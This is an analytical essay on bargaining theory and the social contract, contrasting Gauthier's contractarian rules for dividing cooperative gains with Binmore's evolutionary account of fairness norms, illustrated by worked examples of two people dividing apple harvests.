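Bargaining theorists measure gains in utility, a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. If Ben thinks three crates for certain are as good as a coin toss between none and six, then six crates are twice as far above none on his utility scale as three are. These comparisons fix the relative sizes of the gaps on Ben's scale but not the size of its units, just as a physicist can record the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

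Suppose we change Ben's scale so that each crate counts as 2 instead of 1, while Ben himself stays the same. The product of the gains doubles at every outcome, so the Nash solution still gives six crates to each. Relative concessions are fractions, so they stay the same too. But the equal-gains outcome changes from six crates each to eight for Ada and four for Ben, which gives each of them 8 units.

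So nobody can apply the equal-gains rule without first deciding how much one of Ben's units is worth in Ada's units. Binmore makes such comparisons with numbers he calls social indices. Gauthier wants a rule that doesn't need these comparisons, since a bargainer who cares only about her own aims has no reason to care how her satisfaction compares with anyone else's.

### What a threat is worth

Now suppose Ada could destroy four crates that Ben already owns, without losing anything herself. If she will destroy them unless they agree, the disagreement point is (0, −4). Ben might hand over some of his own apples to save the rest, so the most Ada could gain rises from 12 to 16. The most Ben could gain, counted from −4, is 10.

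| | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash solution** | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |
| **Equal gains** | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |
| **Minimax relative concession** | 8, 4 | 9.85, 2.15 |

Ada can get no more by herself than before, but the Nash solution now maximizes *a* × (*b* + 4), which is largest when both factors are 8. Gauthier's rule gives each party the same fraction of their possible gain, so *a*/16 = (*b* + 4)/10. Since *a* + *b* = 12, *a* is about 9.85 and *b* is about 2.15.

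Ada's threat gains her about two crates under any of the rules, though she never has to carry it out. She would get more if she could destroy more. Under the Nash solution, Ben would lose another half a crate for each further crate she could destroy. If she could destroy twelve crates, he would do a morning's picking for nothing. If she could destroy twenty, he would give her the whole harvest and four of his own crates, and he would still prefer this to no agreement.

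The economist James Buchanan started bargaining from the situation people would reach if each did what was best for themselves without any agreement. John Harsanyi, a game theorist, started from the threat point, where people do whatever most strengthens their bargaining position, even if it leaves them worse off. If destroying Ben's apples left Ada worse off by the equivalent of one crate, she would have no reason to do it except to strengthen her bargaining position, so Buchanan's starting point would be (0, 0). Harsanyi's would be (−1, −4), and the Nash solution from there is (7.5, 4.5). But Buchanan's starting point can still include force that benefits the person using it. If Ada could steal the four crates without losing anything herself, his starting point would be (4, −4), and the Nash solution would be (10, 2).

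Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, rejects both proposals. He argues that the starting point must exclude all advantage-taking, and he uses the Lockean proviso to test for it.

### The Lockean proviso

John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick interpreted this condition as a rule against acquiring things in ways that make other people worse off. Gauthier extends the rule from acquisition to conduct in general. In *Providing for Rights*, Hubin and Lambeth (1988) consider his clearest formulation to be the one that forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another". To decide whether Ada worsens Ben's situation, Gauthier compares it with what Ben could expect in her absence. He makes an exception where she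 could avoid worsening Ben's position only by worsening her own.

Gauthier wants to rule out profiting from harm, but not all harm. In one of his examples, a fisherman dumps waste that kills a downstream neighbour's fish. This doesn't violate the proviso, because the fisherman would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. Similarly, Ada might not violate it by smashing Ben's crates out of spite. But if she threatens to smash them to get more apples, she profits from her power to leave him worse off than he would be without her. She therefore has to bargain from (0, 0), and Gauthier's rule gives her eight crates. She would also get eight crates by threatening Ben under the Nash solution, so the proviso alone doesn't settle how much she can fairly take.

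Gauthier also uses the proviso to derive rights that people have before any agreement. In the absence of others, a person could use her own powers but not theirs, so she doesn't gain at anyone's expense by continuing to use her own. Using theirs would benefit her and interfere with their own use of them. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to her own body and abilities, and brings this right to the bargaining.

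Hubin and Lambeth like the idea of starting from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they think the proviso gives the wrong account of those rights. They imagine a region with two slave owners, one cruel and the other worse. Without the first, the second would own all the slaves, so the first owner's slaves are better off than they would be in his absence. By Gauthier's measure he therefore does not worsen their situation, although he profits from it. They also object that Gauthier's exception would allow someone to do enormous harm to others to avoid a trivial loss to himself.

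The word "absence" is also hard to define. If it means that a person never existed, parents could treat their children very badly without making them worse off, since the children would not exist without their parents. If it means that the person is temporarily away, almost anyone who loses a competition has been wronged, because the loser would have won if the winner had stayed home.

In another of their cases, two farmers live at opposite ends of a valley, and one is much better at farming. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, would next prefer to be the only one, and would least like to be the worse of two. By farming well, the skilled farmer makes himself better off, and his rival worse off, than each would be alone. The proviso therefore forbids him to use his talents fully unless he buys his rival's consent. This seems absurd, and it would distort the bargain by letting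 the rival sell something that was never his.

Gauthier excludes the case by assuming that the bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. Hubin and Lambeth answer that real people care about their standing, and that an agreement among imaginary people who don't care may give real people no reason to comply. In the assumption's favour, Cudd and Eftekhari cite Susan Dimock's argument that if people bring their affections to the bargaining, others can exploit them. She is thinking especially of women raised to put other people's welfare before their own. If Ben is fond of Ada and would be happy for her to have ten crates, a rule that counts his fondness as a preference will help her take them.

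### Masters and slaves

Gauthier uses a story about a society of masters and slaves to explain why Ada has reason to respect the proviso, even if her threat is worth two crates. The masters make the slaves work by force, which is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. Both groups would gain if the slaves served willingly, so they agree to end the coercion and continue the service. The masters free the slaves, who then stop serving them.

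Suppose that slavery gives a master 5 and a slave −10, compared with what each would have in the other's absence. These invented figures include the 3 that the master spends on guards and the 4 that the slave loses through beatings. If the slave served without guards or beatings, the master would get 8 and the slave −6, so both would gain by agreeing to this. But once the guards have gone, the former slave can walk away and get 0. He accepted −6 only because the alternative was −10, and the agreement has removed that alternative.

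He did agree, though, and constrained maximizers keep their agreements. Gauthier's reply depends on a distinction that Koons (1994) sets out in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. A person disposed to narrow compliance cooperates only if she gets at least a fair share. A trustworthy person disposed to broad compliance will also cooperate when she gets less. Gauthier argues that narrow compliance is the rational disposition, so the former slave can be fully rational and trustworthy and still refuse to serve. If the masters want willing cooperation, they have to offer terms that don't reflect their past use of force.

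The story gives good reason to think that forced terms won't survive the end of the force. It doesn't show that the masters were irrational to use force, or that they should give it up. They could keep the guards in a nearby barracks and call them out when necessary. Ada's position is even stronger, because she can renew her threat every autumn. If the two crates she gets from the threat are worth more to her than what she gives up to stay able to destroy Ben's crates, she gains by keeping it up, and Ben has an ordinary self-interested reason to keep handing over the two crates.

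Gauthier could reply that Ben should become someone who visibly refuses any terms that reflect a threat. Ada would then gain nothing by threatening him, and without his cooperation she would get no apples. That may well be good advice for Ben, but Ada could equally become someone who visibly refuses to take less than her threat would earn her. Ben would then have to give in or lose four crates. The argument for acquiring useful dispositions applies to both of them, and it doesn't favour the one with the better moral case.

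Gauthier claims only that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, not that it always collapses. He says such cooperation depends on ideologies, entrenched history and differences in technology, which undermine the equal rationality that an impartial morality depends on. This is a sound objection for somebody who wants an impartial morality, but a master who has better weapons, and whose slaves believe they were born to serve, may not want one.

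Cudd and Eftekhari describe the resulting difficulty for contractarians. Without constraints on the starting point, people may agree to terms that merely reflect their threats. But if the constraints come from morality, the agreement is no longer the source of the moral rules, and it isn't clear what it contributes. Gauthier tries to escape by showing that the proviso is itself a condition of rational compliance. He succeeds where the stronger party needs willing cooperation and can't easily keep up the pressure. Outside those conditions, he seems to be relying on the idea that people should deal with each other as equals, which a contractualist would accept at once but a contractarian is supposed to derive from self-interest.

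Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues that other contractarians use the wrong baseline. He agrees that it is irrational to comply with a division that makes one worse off, but he measures worse off from the disagreement point, whereas Gauthier measures it from the no-interaction baseline. On Viminitz's baseline, it can be rational for Ben to settle for four crates when the alternative is to lose four. This is a more convincing account of what a self-interested person would put up with. But anyone who adopts it and also identifies morality with the terms of rational bargains must accept that Ada can get a larger share just by finding more of Ben's property to destroy.

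### Equal rationality and equal shares

Even from a suitable starting point, people have to agree on one division. The Nash solution and Gauthier's rule both assume symmetry, which means that if the possible outcomes would look the same after the parties swapped places, the parties should gain equally. Suppose Ben has a bigger cellar and can use all twelve crates. Both rules then give (6, 6), mostly because they assume symmetry.

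Without the symmetry requirement, many other rules are possible. For example, one could multiply Ben's gain by the cube of Ada's and choose the outcome with the largest result, which is (9, 3). Like the Nash solution, this rule leaves no way to make one person better off without making the other worse off, doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, and isn't affected by removing outcomes it didn't select. Different weights would give any other split.

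Two rational people could end up at (9, 3). Suppose each writes down a number of crates without seeing the other's number. They get what they asked for if the numbers add up to no more than twelve, and nothing otherwise. If Ben expects Ada to ask for nine, his best reply is three, and if she expects him to ask for three, her best reply is nine. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is every other way of dividing the twelve crates. They might have these expectations because whoever owns the ladder has always taken nine crates. Ben may resent the custom, but if he is sure that Ada will ask for nine this year, he can expect to get nothing by asking for six.

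Cudd and Eftekhari cite John Thrasher, who argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint and doesn't follow from rationality. If Thrasher is right, contractarians aren't entitled to assume symmetry, because they are supposed to derive impartiality from the agreement. Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions once they are clear that they are asking what rational people would agree to if they deliberated about how to organise society.

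This reply has some force. People who are deliberating about all their institutions at once can't take the custom about ladders for granted, since it is one of the things they are deliberating about. If their deliberation must lead to a single outcome, and only their names distinguish Ada from Ben, the outcome can't favour Ada. But rational deliberation may leave several divisions open, with people needing habit or luck to settle on one. The equilibria in the game with written numbers suggest this, so Thrasher's criticism seems stronger than Thoma's defence for real bargaining. Thoma's defence is more plausible for an imaginary deliberation with no history, although real people then need a reason to care about its result.

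### Maximin proportionate gain

In the early 1990s Gauthier replaced minimax relative concession with the Nash solution, which would change Ada and Ben's outcome in the small-cellar case from (8, 4) to (6, 6). In 2013 he proposed another principle, which would return them to (8, 4).

He calls this principle maximin proportionate gain. As Cudd and Eftekhari explain it, a person's cooperative minimum is her payoff when she gets none of the benefits of cooperation, and her cooperative maximum is her payoff when she gets all the benefits that could go to her. Her potential gain is the difference between the two, and her proportionate gain is her actual gain divided by her potential gain. The principle is to choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain of any party as large as possible. At (8, 4), Ada gets 8 of a potential 12 and Ben gets 4 of a potential 6, so both have a proportionate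 gain of 2/3. Any other division would leave one of them with a proportionate gain below 2/3.

In this example, each person's proportional gain equals 1 minus their relative concession, so the new principle must pick the same outcome as the old rule. But Gauthier now argues for that outcome differently. He presents the division as the choice of rational cooperators who want to leave no benefit unused, rather than as the result of haggling between maximizers, so he no longer has to predict who would give way to whom.

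But Ada and Ben also use all the available benefit at (11, 1) and at (6, 6), so Gauthier needs the further premise that cooperation should treat the parties' potential gains alike. This is a reasonable standard of fairness, but an egoist still has no reason of his own to adopt it.

### An agreement that nobody made

No society has ever held the bargaining session that Gauthier describes. Hume objected to theories based on a historical contract, arguing that our ancestors' consent doesn't bind us. A hypothetical contract avoids this objection but faces another, which Cudd and Eftekhari attribute to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: if an agreement is merely hypothetical, nobody has agreed to anything. Even if Ben would have sold Ada his ladder last year for a good price, she can't take it today and leave the money on his doorstep.

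Gauthier can answer that he uses the imaginary agreement as a thought experiment to find out what practical rationality requires of people who can gain by cooperating, not as a promise. This deals with Dworkin's point, but it makes the link between the agreement and rationality more important, and that link is weak. His argument about dispositions gives Ada a reason to become someone who keeps the agreements she actually makes, because others will then make agreements with her. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to keep an agreement she would have made in a situation she was never in.

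Gauthier has to explain why the terms of one imaginary negotiation bind people now, when those of countless others don't. Most people would accept if an eccentric millionaire offered to pay them to spend a day unable to refuse a bet. But nobody has made that offer, so people have no reason to start accepting bad bets just because they would have agreed to.

In 2013 Gauthier suggested that since people can't hold the negotiation, following the principles they would have chosen in it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but an egoist might not care whether society resembles a voluntary association, or might not care enough to give up a large profit for it.

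It is also hard to work out what the principles would be. The parties are supposed to know their talents and possessions, but they may count only what they could have acquired without violating the proviso. Almost everyone's present wealth depends partly on past conquest or theft. To find the right starting point, people would have to work out how much each of them would own if none of this had happened, and often who would have been born.

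Gauthier's best reply is probably more modest. If Ada's neighbours cooperate only with people who accept roughly the terms his rule recommends, she has a present reason to accept them, since otherwise she will pick no apples. That reason doesn't depend on an imaginary promise, but it comes from what her neighbours will in fact accept. If they all thought six crates each was fair, she would have the same kind of reason to take six, however well Gauthier could argue for eight.

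## Binmore on fairness as a way of choosing among stable arrangements

Binmore builds his theory on the reasons people have to take whatever share their neighbours regard as fair. He asks why people come to regard one division as fair and why they stick to it. He argues that a society usually has many stable ways of living together, and that fairness evolved as a way to settle on one of them without a fight.

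### Rules that must enforce themselves

Binmore calls all of people's dealings with each other the game of life. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, explains that its rules include the limits that physics, biology and technology place on what people can do. Nobody can break these rules, so Binmore doesn't count laws among them. He thinks of laws as well-codified conventions, and points out that the police and judges who enforce them are also players with their own interests. If their duties conflict with their incentives for long enough, he expects their institutions to end up serving the officials instead of the public.

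Hobbes relied on a sovereign to make people keep their covenants. But someone also has to make the sovereign's officers do their jobs, and there is no one outside the game to do it. Binmore concludes that a social contract can last only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of life, meaning that each person does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. He uses "social contract" to mean the common understandings that let people coordinate on one such equilibrium.

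This rules out cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but the folk theorem shows how much cooperation it allows when people keep meeting.

### A proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Adam and Eve play the Prisoner's Dilemma every day, with no fixed last day. Each gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each puts on tomorrow's payoff compared with today's. A payoff the day after tomorrow then has weight *δ*², and so on.

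Both follow what game theorists call the grim strategy. They cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on they defect for ever. If Adam keeps cooperating, he gets 2 every day, which is worth

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

If he defects today, he gets 3. Eve then defects every day, and the best he can do is defect as well, for 1 a day. This is worth

3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so

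*δ* ≥ 1/2.

Adam can't improve on this by waiting a week before he defects, because he will face the same comparison then. Eve's punishment is also self-enforcing, because once both are defecting, either would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone. So if each gives tomorrow at least half the weight of today, they can cooperate indefinitely without a government and without caring about each other.

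The general theorem uses the same threat. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he responds as well as he can to what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Any pattern of play that gives each player more than his minimax payoff on average can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, because each of them would lose in the long run by triggering the punishment.

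Binmore finds something like the grim strategy in the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without written contracts for examination and exclude anyone they suspect of misconduct. He thinks people who live together rarely use this strategy, since the next offender may be a friend or themselves. They use smaller punishments, such as a gruff greeting, and often don't notice that they are punishing anyone.

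The theorem needs three conditions. The players must be patient, they must expect to keep dealing with each other, and they must be able to find out who has cheated. Doubt about meeting again has the same effect as impatience. If Adam gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 but thinks there is only an even chance that he and Eve will meet again, his effective weight is 0.45, and he will cheat. If they both know which day is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate on that day. Neither can then lose any future cooperation by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation on every earlier day.

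To see how much monitoring matters, suppose that the players detect cheating only with probability *m*, and carry on as usual when they don't detect it. Adam still gains 1 by cheating, but he now loses future cooperation only with probability *m*. Cooperation holds when *m* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). If half of all cheating is detected, he must value tomorrow at least two thirds as much as today. If only a tenth is detected, he must value tomorrow more than nine tenths as much as today.

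### Too many equilibria

The theorem explains how cooperation can last, but does little to settle what form it will take. Suppose Adam and Eve both cooperate for two days, then Adam defects on the third while Eve cooperates, and the pattern repeats. Adam averages 2⅓ a day and Eve 1⅓. Eve still does better than the 1 she would get if cooperation broke down, so the grim strategy can hold her to the pattern. A weight of 0.85 on the next day is enough. The pattern is also efficient, since no other would give Eve more without giving Adam less. It is therefore an efficient equilibrium that is better for both of them than mutual defection, but so is cooperating every day, which gives each of them 2.

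Binmore thinks competition between groups removes some of the possible stable arrangements. According to Seabright's (2006) account of his theory in *The evolution of fairness norms*, people learn norms from their society by education, persuasion and imitation, and the norms of societies that succeed against their rivals spread fastest. This should favour groups that waste less. The process is slow, though, and Ślepowroński notes that a society may get stuck at an inefficient equilibrium, for instance when a new technology makes better arrangements possible but nobody has moved to one.

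A group can reach many different efficient equilibria, and its members will disagree about which is best. A leader could choose for them, but Binmore believes that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and needed another way to choose. He compares fairness to the convention of driving on the left, since agreeing on any equilibrium is better than agreeing on none. Unlike drivers, however, the members care which one they get. Binmore therefore sees fairness as a way to choose among balances of power that are already stable, and says it cannot replace power.

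### From sharing food to the original position

Binmore believes that human fairness norms share a structure that Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked readers to imagine choosing the rules of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides which place in that society they would occupy. People who could end up in any position will care about what happens to those at the bottom. Rawls defended this device with arguments derived from Kant. Binmore rejects them and thinks the device appeals to people because they already use something like it when they share a dish or take turns.

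Binmore's account of how people came to use fairness norms begins with food sharing. Vampire bats starve if they go about sixty hours without blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for an unrelated roost-mate, most often one that has helped it before. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) also quotes the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who wrote that "it is scarcity and not sufficiency that makes people generous". When food is scarce, someone who gives it away today may need some tomorrow.

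Suppose that each day either Adam or Eve, with equal chances, finds four meals, and the other finds nothing. Eating four meals is worth 10, eating two is worth 8, and eating none is worth 0. Each gets an average of 5 a day if they don't share, and 8 if they split the food equally. On any given day the lucky one gives up 2 by sharing, but would lose an average of 3 on every later day if the arrangement collapsed. Sharing is therefore an equilibrium if each gives tomorrow at least two fifths of the weight of today.

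Before Adam and Eve go out, neither knows who will be lucky. They can agree on how to share by each considering whether they would like the arrangement if they were lucky and if they were unlucky. This veil of uncertainty is real, because Adam may actually come home with nothing. The original position takes more imagination, because he has to suppose that he might turn out to be Eve, which he knows is impossible.

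Binmore tries to bridge the gap in small steps. Evolution has given animals some concern for relatives, in proportion to the genes they are likely to share, so that a full cousin's welfare counts for an eighth of one's own. People therefore already weighed their relatives' outcomes alongside their own. Later they adopted outsiders into the clan and treated them as honorary relatives. Binmore guesses that they sometimes applied family rules to strangers by mistake, which usually left them worse off. Occasionally the family rule also led to an equilibrium of the wider game, and the habit could survive.

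### Comparing Ada's gains with Ben's

To choose behind the veil, people must be able to compare one life with another. Binmore says they do this with empathetic preferences, such as a preference for being a modest Eve in a fig leaf over being Adam with an apple to eat. Someone with this preference need not care what happens to either of them. She takes on Eve's tastes when she imagines being Eve, and Adam's when she imagines being Adam, and then says which she would rather be.

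The game theorist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a consistent set of such preferences amounts to a rate of exchange between one person's units of utility and the other's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a social index, and only the ratio between the indices matters. If Ada's index is 2 and Ben's is 1, two of Ada's units count for as much as one of Ben's.

Binmore thinks people pick up these indices from their culture by imitating those they admire, not by working them out. He compares fairness with language. In his view, all humans share a deep structure of language, though French and Japanese children learn to speak differently. Similarly, he thinks everyone uses the original position, but societies disagree about what is fair because they use different indices in it.

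### Why enforcement changes what is fair

Harsanyi and Rawls both started from the original position. Harsanyi concluded that people behind the veil would choose to maximize total utility, while Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst off. Binmore thinks that Harsanyi reasoned correctly from his assumptions, but that both were wrong to assume people would keep the imaginary agreement once the veil was lifted. Rawls relied on a duty to comply, which Binmore calls wishful thinking.

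An example shows what difference this makes. Ada and Ben can pick twelve crates of apples together, but they get nothing if they fail to agree. Ben can use at most six crates. Ada's index is 2 and Ben's is 1. A person behind the veil thinks she is equally likely to be Ada or Ben. She values being Ada with *a* crates at *a*/2 and being Ben with *b* crates at *b*.

Suppose first that an outside power will enforce any agreement the two parties make behind the veil. Both then want the highest average, so they maximize *a*/2 + *b*. A crate adds 1/2 to this sum if Ada gets it and 1 if Ben does, so they give Ben all he can use. The result is (6, 6), which makes being Ada worth 3 and being Ben worth 6, for an average of 4.5.

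Now suppose that nobody will enforce the agreement. The person who turns out to be Ada has 3 but would expect 4.5 from a fresh draw, so she demands one. In Binmore's theory anyone may do this, and an agreement survives only if nobody wants a fresh draw. Being Ada must therefore be worth the same as being Ben, so *a*/2 = *b*. If they waste no apples, they reach (8, 4), which is worth 4 to either of them. Behind the veil, both would have preferred the average of 4.5, but they settle for 4 because neither can count on the other to accept a bad draw.

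Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, states the two results in general form. Let *x* be what a person gets, *s* what they have under the existing arrangement, and *w* their social index. With outside enforcement, Adam and Eve maximize

*x*ₐ/*w*ₐ + *x*ₑ/*w*ₑ.

Without it, they look for the best outcome at which

(*x*ₐ − *s*ₐ)/*w*ₐ = (*x*ₑ − *s*ₑ)/*w*ₑ.

A high index is a disadvantage under the first rule and an advantage under the second. Binmore calls the second rule egalitarian because it equalizes gains after dividing them by the indices, even though it gives Ada twice as many crates as Ben. The rule also makes the smaller of the two adjusted gains as large as possible, so Binmore reaches a conclusion close to Rawls's by a different argument.

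Gauthier's 1986 rule also gives (8, 4), but only because Ben's cellar is small. Binmore's rule would still give Ada eight crates if Ben could store all twelve, as long as people had learned to give her an index of 2.

The demand for a new draw is the hardest step to accept, since there was never a draw. Ada knows that she is Ada, and no second draw could turn her into Ben. Binmore can answer that Ada and Ben need only expect each other to act on the draw's result, even if neither believes in the draw. Since (8, 4) is an equilibrium of their repeated dealings, each then does best by acting on it too. This explains why they would keep to (8, 4) once they expected it, but it doesn't show that people without that expectation would arrive at it by imagining draws and redraws. Binmore therefore needs evidence that real fairness norms have this form.

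He also argues that custom adjusts the indices over time until the egalitarian outcome is the same as the Nash bargaining solution, which is what rational people would get by bargaining face to face with whatever power they had. For Ada and Ben that is (6, 6), so Ada's index would fall until it equalled Ben's. But if Ada could destroy four of Ben's crates, and both bargained from the starting point that she would, the Nash solution would be (8, 4), and people would eventually come to see that as fair. Binmore himself writes that this process wears away the moral content of a fairness norm. Fairness would then make an independent difference mainly when circumstances had changed and custom had not yet adjusted. Rawls designed the veil to keep status and power out of people's judgments about justice, and Ślepowroński reports the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash's objection that Binmore's version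 lets them back in through the indices.

### Foragers and experiments on sharing

Binmore's main evidence comes from societies that still lived entirely by hunting and gathering when anthropologists studied them. These societies, from Greenland to the Kalahari, had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very widely. Because they lived far apart in very different environments, Binmore infers that they drew on a common human instinct.

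The evidence fits his theory less neatly than this suggests. Among modern foragers, the whole band first ridicules and then ostracizes anyone who won't share. Binmore concedes that public opinion therefore acts as an outside enforcer of bargains between any two members. His theory implies that this should produce utilitarian sharing, and he says anthropologists report something close to it. To explain why humans instinctively favor the egalitarian rule instead, he supposes that the bands in which the instinct evolved were more anarchic. Anyone facing punishment could have left for the empty land around them, so each pair would have had to police its own bargains, as the bats do.

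Binmore works through a case in which Adam needs food more than Eve does but Eve is the better hunter. If they are unrelated and a modern band enforces sharing between them, each gets half of a kill. If they have to police the deal themselves, Eve gets five sixths. So the sharing that anthropologists have seen could be very different from the sharing that he thinks shaped human instincts. Nobody can observe a prehistoric band, and he admits that this part of his account is speculative.

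The evolutionary psychologists David Erdal and Andrew Whiten reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that foragers share more than kinship or reciprocity can explain. They found that group members watch one another constantly to stop anyone taking too much. Binmore replies that this vigilance is itself a form of reciprocity, since the folk theorem allows someone other than the victim to punish a breach. He is right, and this makes his general claim about self-policing contracts more plausible, but it doesn't help show that foragers decide what is fair by imagining that they might be each other.

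His second source is equity theory, from social psychology. In experiments on sharing, psychologists found that people tend to think a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to their worth, so that *g*ₐ/*w*ₐ = *g*ₑ/*w*ₑ, where *g* is a person's gain and *w* is a measure of worth. Binmore's egalitarian rule has exactly this form. But if researchers can choose the measure of worth after seeing the result, the equation fits any division in which both people gain. For example, it fits (8, 4) with worth indices of 2 and 1, and (9, 3) with indices of 3 and 1. Researchers can test the equation only when they can estimate the indices separately from the result. Binmore does make a testable prediction, that fairness norms in all well-established societies should respond in the same direction to changes in need, ability, effort and status.

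Binmore also hopes that reformers can apply the original position to large political questions. Ślepowroński thinks this conflicts with Binmore's own frequent criticism of people who take a norm out of the setting in which it evolved. A habit that helps two people share a meal may be a poor guide to taxing millions of strangers. Ślepowroński also complains that Binmore hardly compares the original position with the markets and hierarchies that large societies already use to coordinate.

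### Sugden's crossroads

In a comment printed with Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play*, Sugden says the theory seems to be the work of two Binmores. One follows Hume and wants to know how real norms evolved. The other is a mathematical game theorist who takes his account of fairness from Harsanyi's and Nash's studies of ideally rational agents. Sugden agrees with the first but doubts that evolution would have produced the kind of fairness the second describes.

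Sugden illustrates a problem with Binmore's theory using two drivers who reach a crossroads from opposite directions, one of whom wants to turn across the other's path. According to the theory, each driver implicitly works out the bargain they would strike behind a veil of ignorance. In Sugden's experience, however, whoever arrives first goes first. He follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he resents people who break it because they make him worse off. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply in new places. Drivers can follow it without comparing utilities or imagining being someone else.

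Binmore replies that he is using the rational and evolutionary interpretations of one idea, Nash equilibrium, and that a theorist can sometimes learn about one by studying the other. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but not Sugden's main point. "First come, first served" is also an equilibrium. Evolution stops at equilibria, but that doesn't show that it would equip people with Binmore's method of choosing among them.

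Binmore's account is more plausible where no simple convention applies. Guests at a dinner can't use arrival times to decide how much to leave for someone who missed lunch, and people often do try to see such questions from the other person's side. But these cases support only the claim that people sometimes put themselves in each other's place, not Binmore's precise rule for dividing gains. Sugden's explanation seems better for many of the everyday examples on which Binmore relies.

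### Seabright's dilemma

Seabright, an economist, accepts most of Binmore's approach but finds a tension in its account of evolution. He asks what use a sense of justice would have been if foragers watched each other closely enough for purely self-interested people to cooperate. They could have settled their differences by bargaining, and anyone with scruples would have done worse than a rival who used all his bargaining power. If they couldn't watch each other that closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but self-interested people would often have cheated, and much of the cooperation would have collapsed. Seabright also complains that Binmore offers no model of how a gene for fairness could have spread.

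The first half of this dilemma seems weaker than the second. Bargaining takes time even among people who can see everything the others do, and they can't bargain over every meal. Binmore thinks fairness works as a shortcut when there is no time to bargain. A group that could divide a carcass without an argument might well do better than one that had to haggle over each piece, but this doesn't explain why a fair-minded individual would do better than a pushy one in the same group.

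The second half raises a serious problem about monitoring. Hunters split up in the forest, and one who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. If everyone is self-interested, a witness also needs a reason to punish him, such as the fear that others will punish her if she doesn't, so somebody must be watching her as well. In the calculation above, self-interested players who catch only a tenth of cheating need to be very patient.

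Seabright's solution is that people evolved to care about more than themselves and their relatives. They return kindness and take revenge even when doing so isn't in their interest. A few such people can have a large effect, because selfish people will then behave well to win their help or avoid their anger. He suggests that these reciprocators prospered because others could recognise them, and he cites a theory that laughter evolved as a signal of goodwill that is hard to fake.

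Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, replies that this suggestion repeats Gauthier's mistake of assuming that people can read each other's dispositions, and that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. This reply isn't enough to defeat the suggestion, because reciprocators, like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, need only recognise each other often enough to benefit from trust, and newspaper stories don't show whether they do.

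Binmore and Seabright also disagree about officials. Binmore follows Hume's advice to design institutions as though everybody were a knave. Seabright thinks that courts and police forces can withstand a few knaves but would not work if everyone were one. A corrupt policeman has to worry about coming before an honest judge. If every judge cared only about her own advantage, society would need far more surveillance than it has. This is a problem for Binmore's claim that officials' own incentives must sustain the social contract, unless those incentives can include a wish to do the job properly.

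### Gintis on large groups and other motives

In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2006) criticizes the folk theorem itself, arguing that the equilibria it describes are not dynamically stable in games with several players. A group may fail to return to such an equilibrium after a disturbance, even if nobody gains by departing from it alone. According to Seabright, Gintis holds that cooperation can break down dramatically if people retaliate even slightly unreliably, for instance because they can't see perfectly what others have done.

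When punishment is permanent, cooperation tends to end sooner in larger groups. Suppose each member of a group appears to cheat by mistake on one day in a hundred, and the first such mistake ends cooperation for good. Two people can expect cooperation to last about fifty days, ten people about ten days, and fifty people fewer than three. Milder punishments let a group recover from mistakes, and Binmore says people living together normally use them. But milder punishments also deter less, so the players must be more patient or better at catching cheats. Gintis's objection therefore doesn't rule out self-policing contracts in large groups, but it does mean the folk theorem alone gives little reason to expect them to last.

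Gintis agrees with Seabright that people have other-regarding preferences, including what he calls strong reciprocity. Binmore doesn't deny that such preferences exist. He traces them to concern for kin and thinks they are usually weak, so that most people will make only small sacrifices for strangers. He relies heavily on how people's behavior changes as they gain experience of a laboratory game. Slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like Gauthier's example of the ten people, where each can pay for something that benefits all, surveys of the many experiments found that about 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

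Binmore's explanation is that new players bring habits from games they play repeatedly at home, and drop them when they learn that the laboratory game is different. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran such an experiment among the Orma, an East African people, her assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, the custom of villagers contributing to projects such as schools. Villagers penalise people who don't contribute to a real *harambee*. The experiment had no penalties, but the players still gave generously, and Ensminger suggested that they did so because the game resembled *harambee*.

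This is a plausible account of generous first moves, but the later decline could have another explanation. A person who is willing to contribute as long as others do will also stop when she sees them holding back. Binmore quotes an American tax commissioner who says that honest taxpayers come to "feel like chumps" when they see others cheating. He uses the remark to show that people learn to cheat, but it describes a conditional contributor at least as well as it describes a selfish person who has found a loophole.

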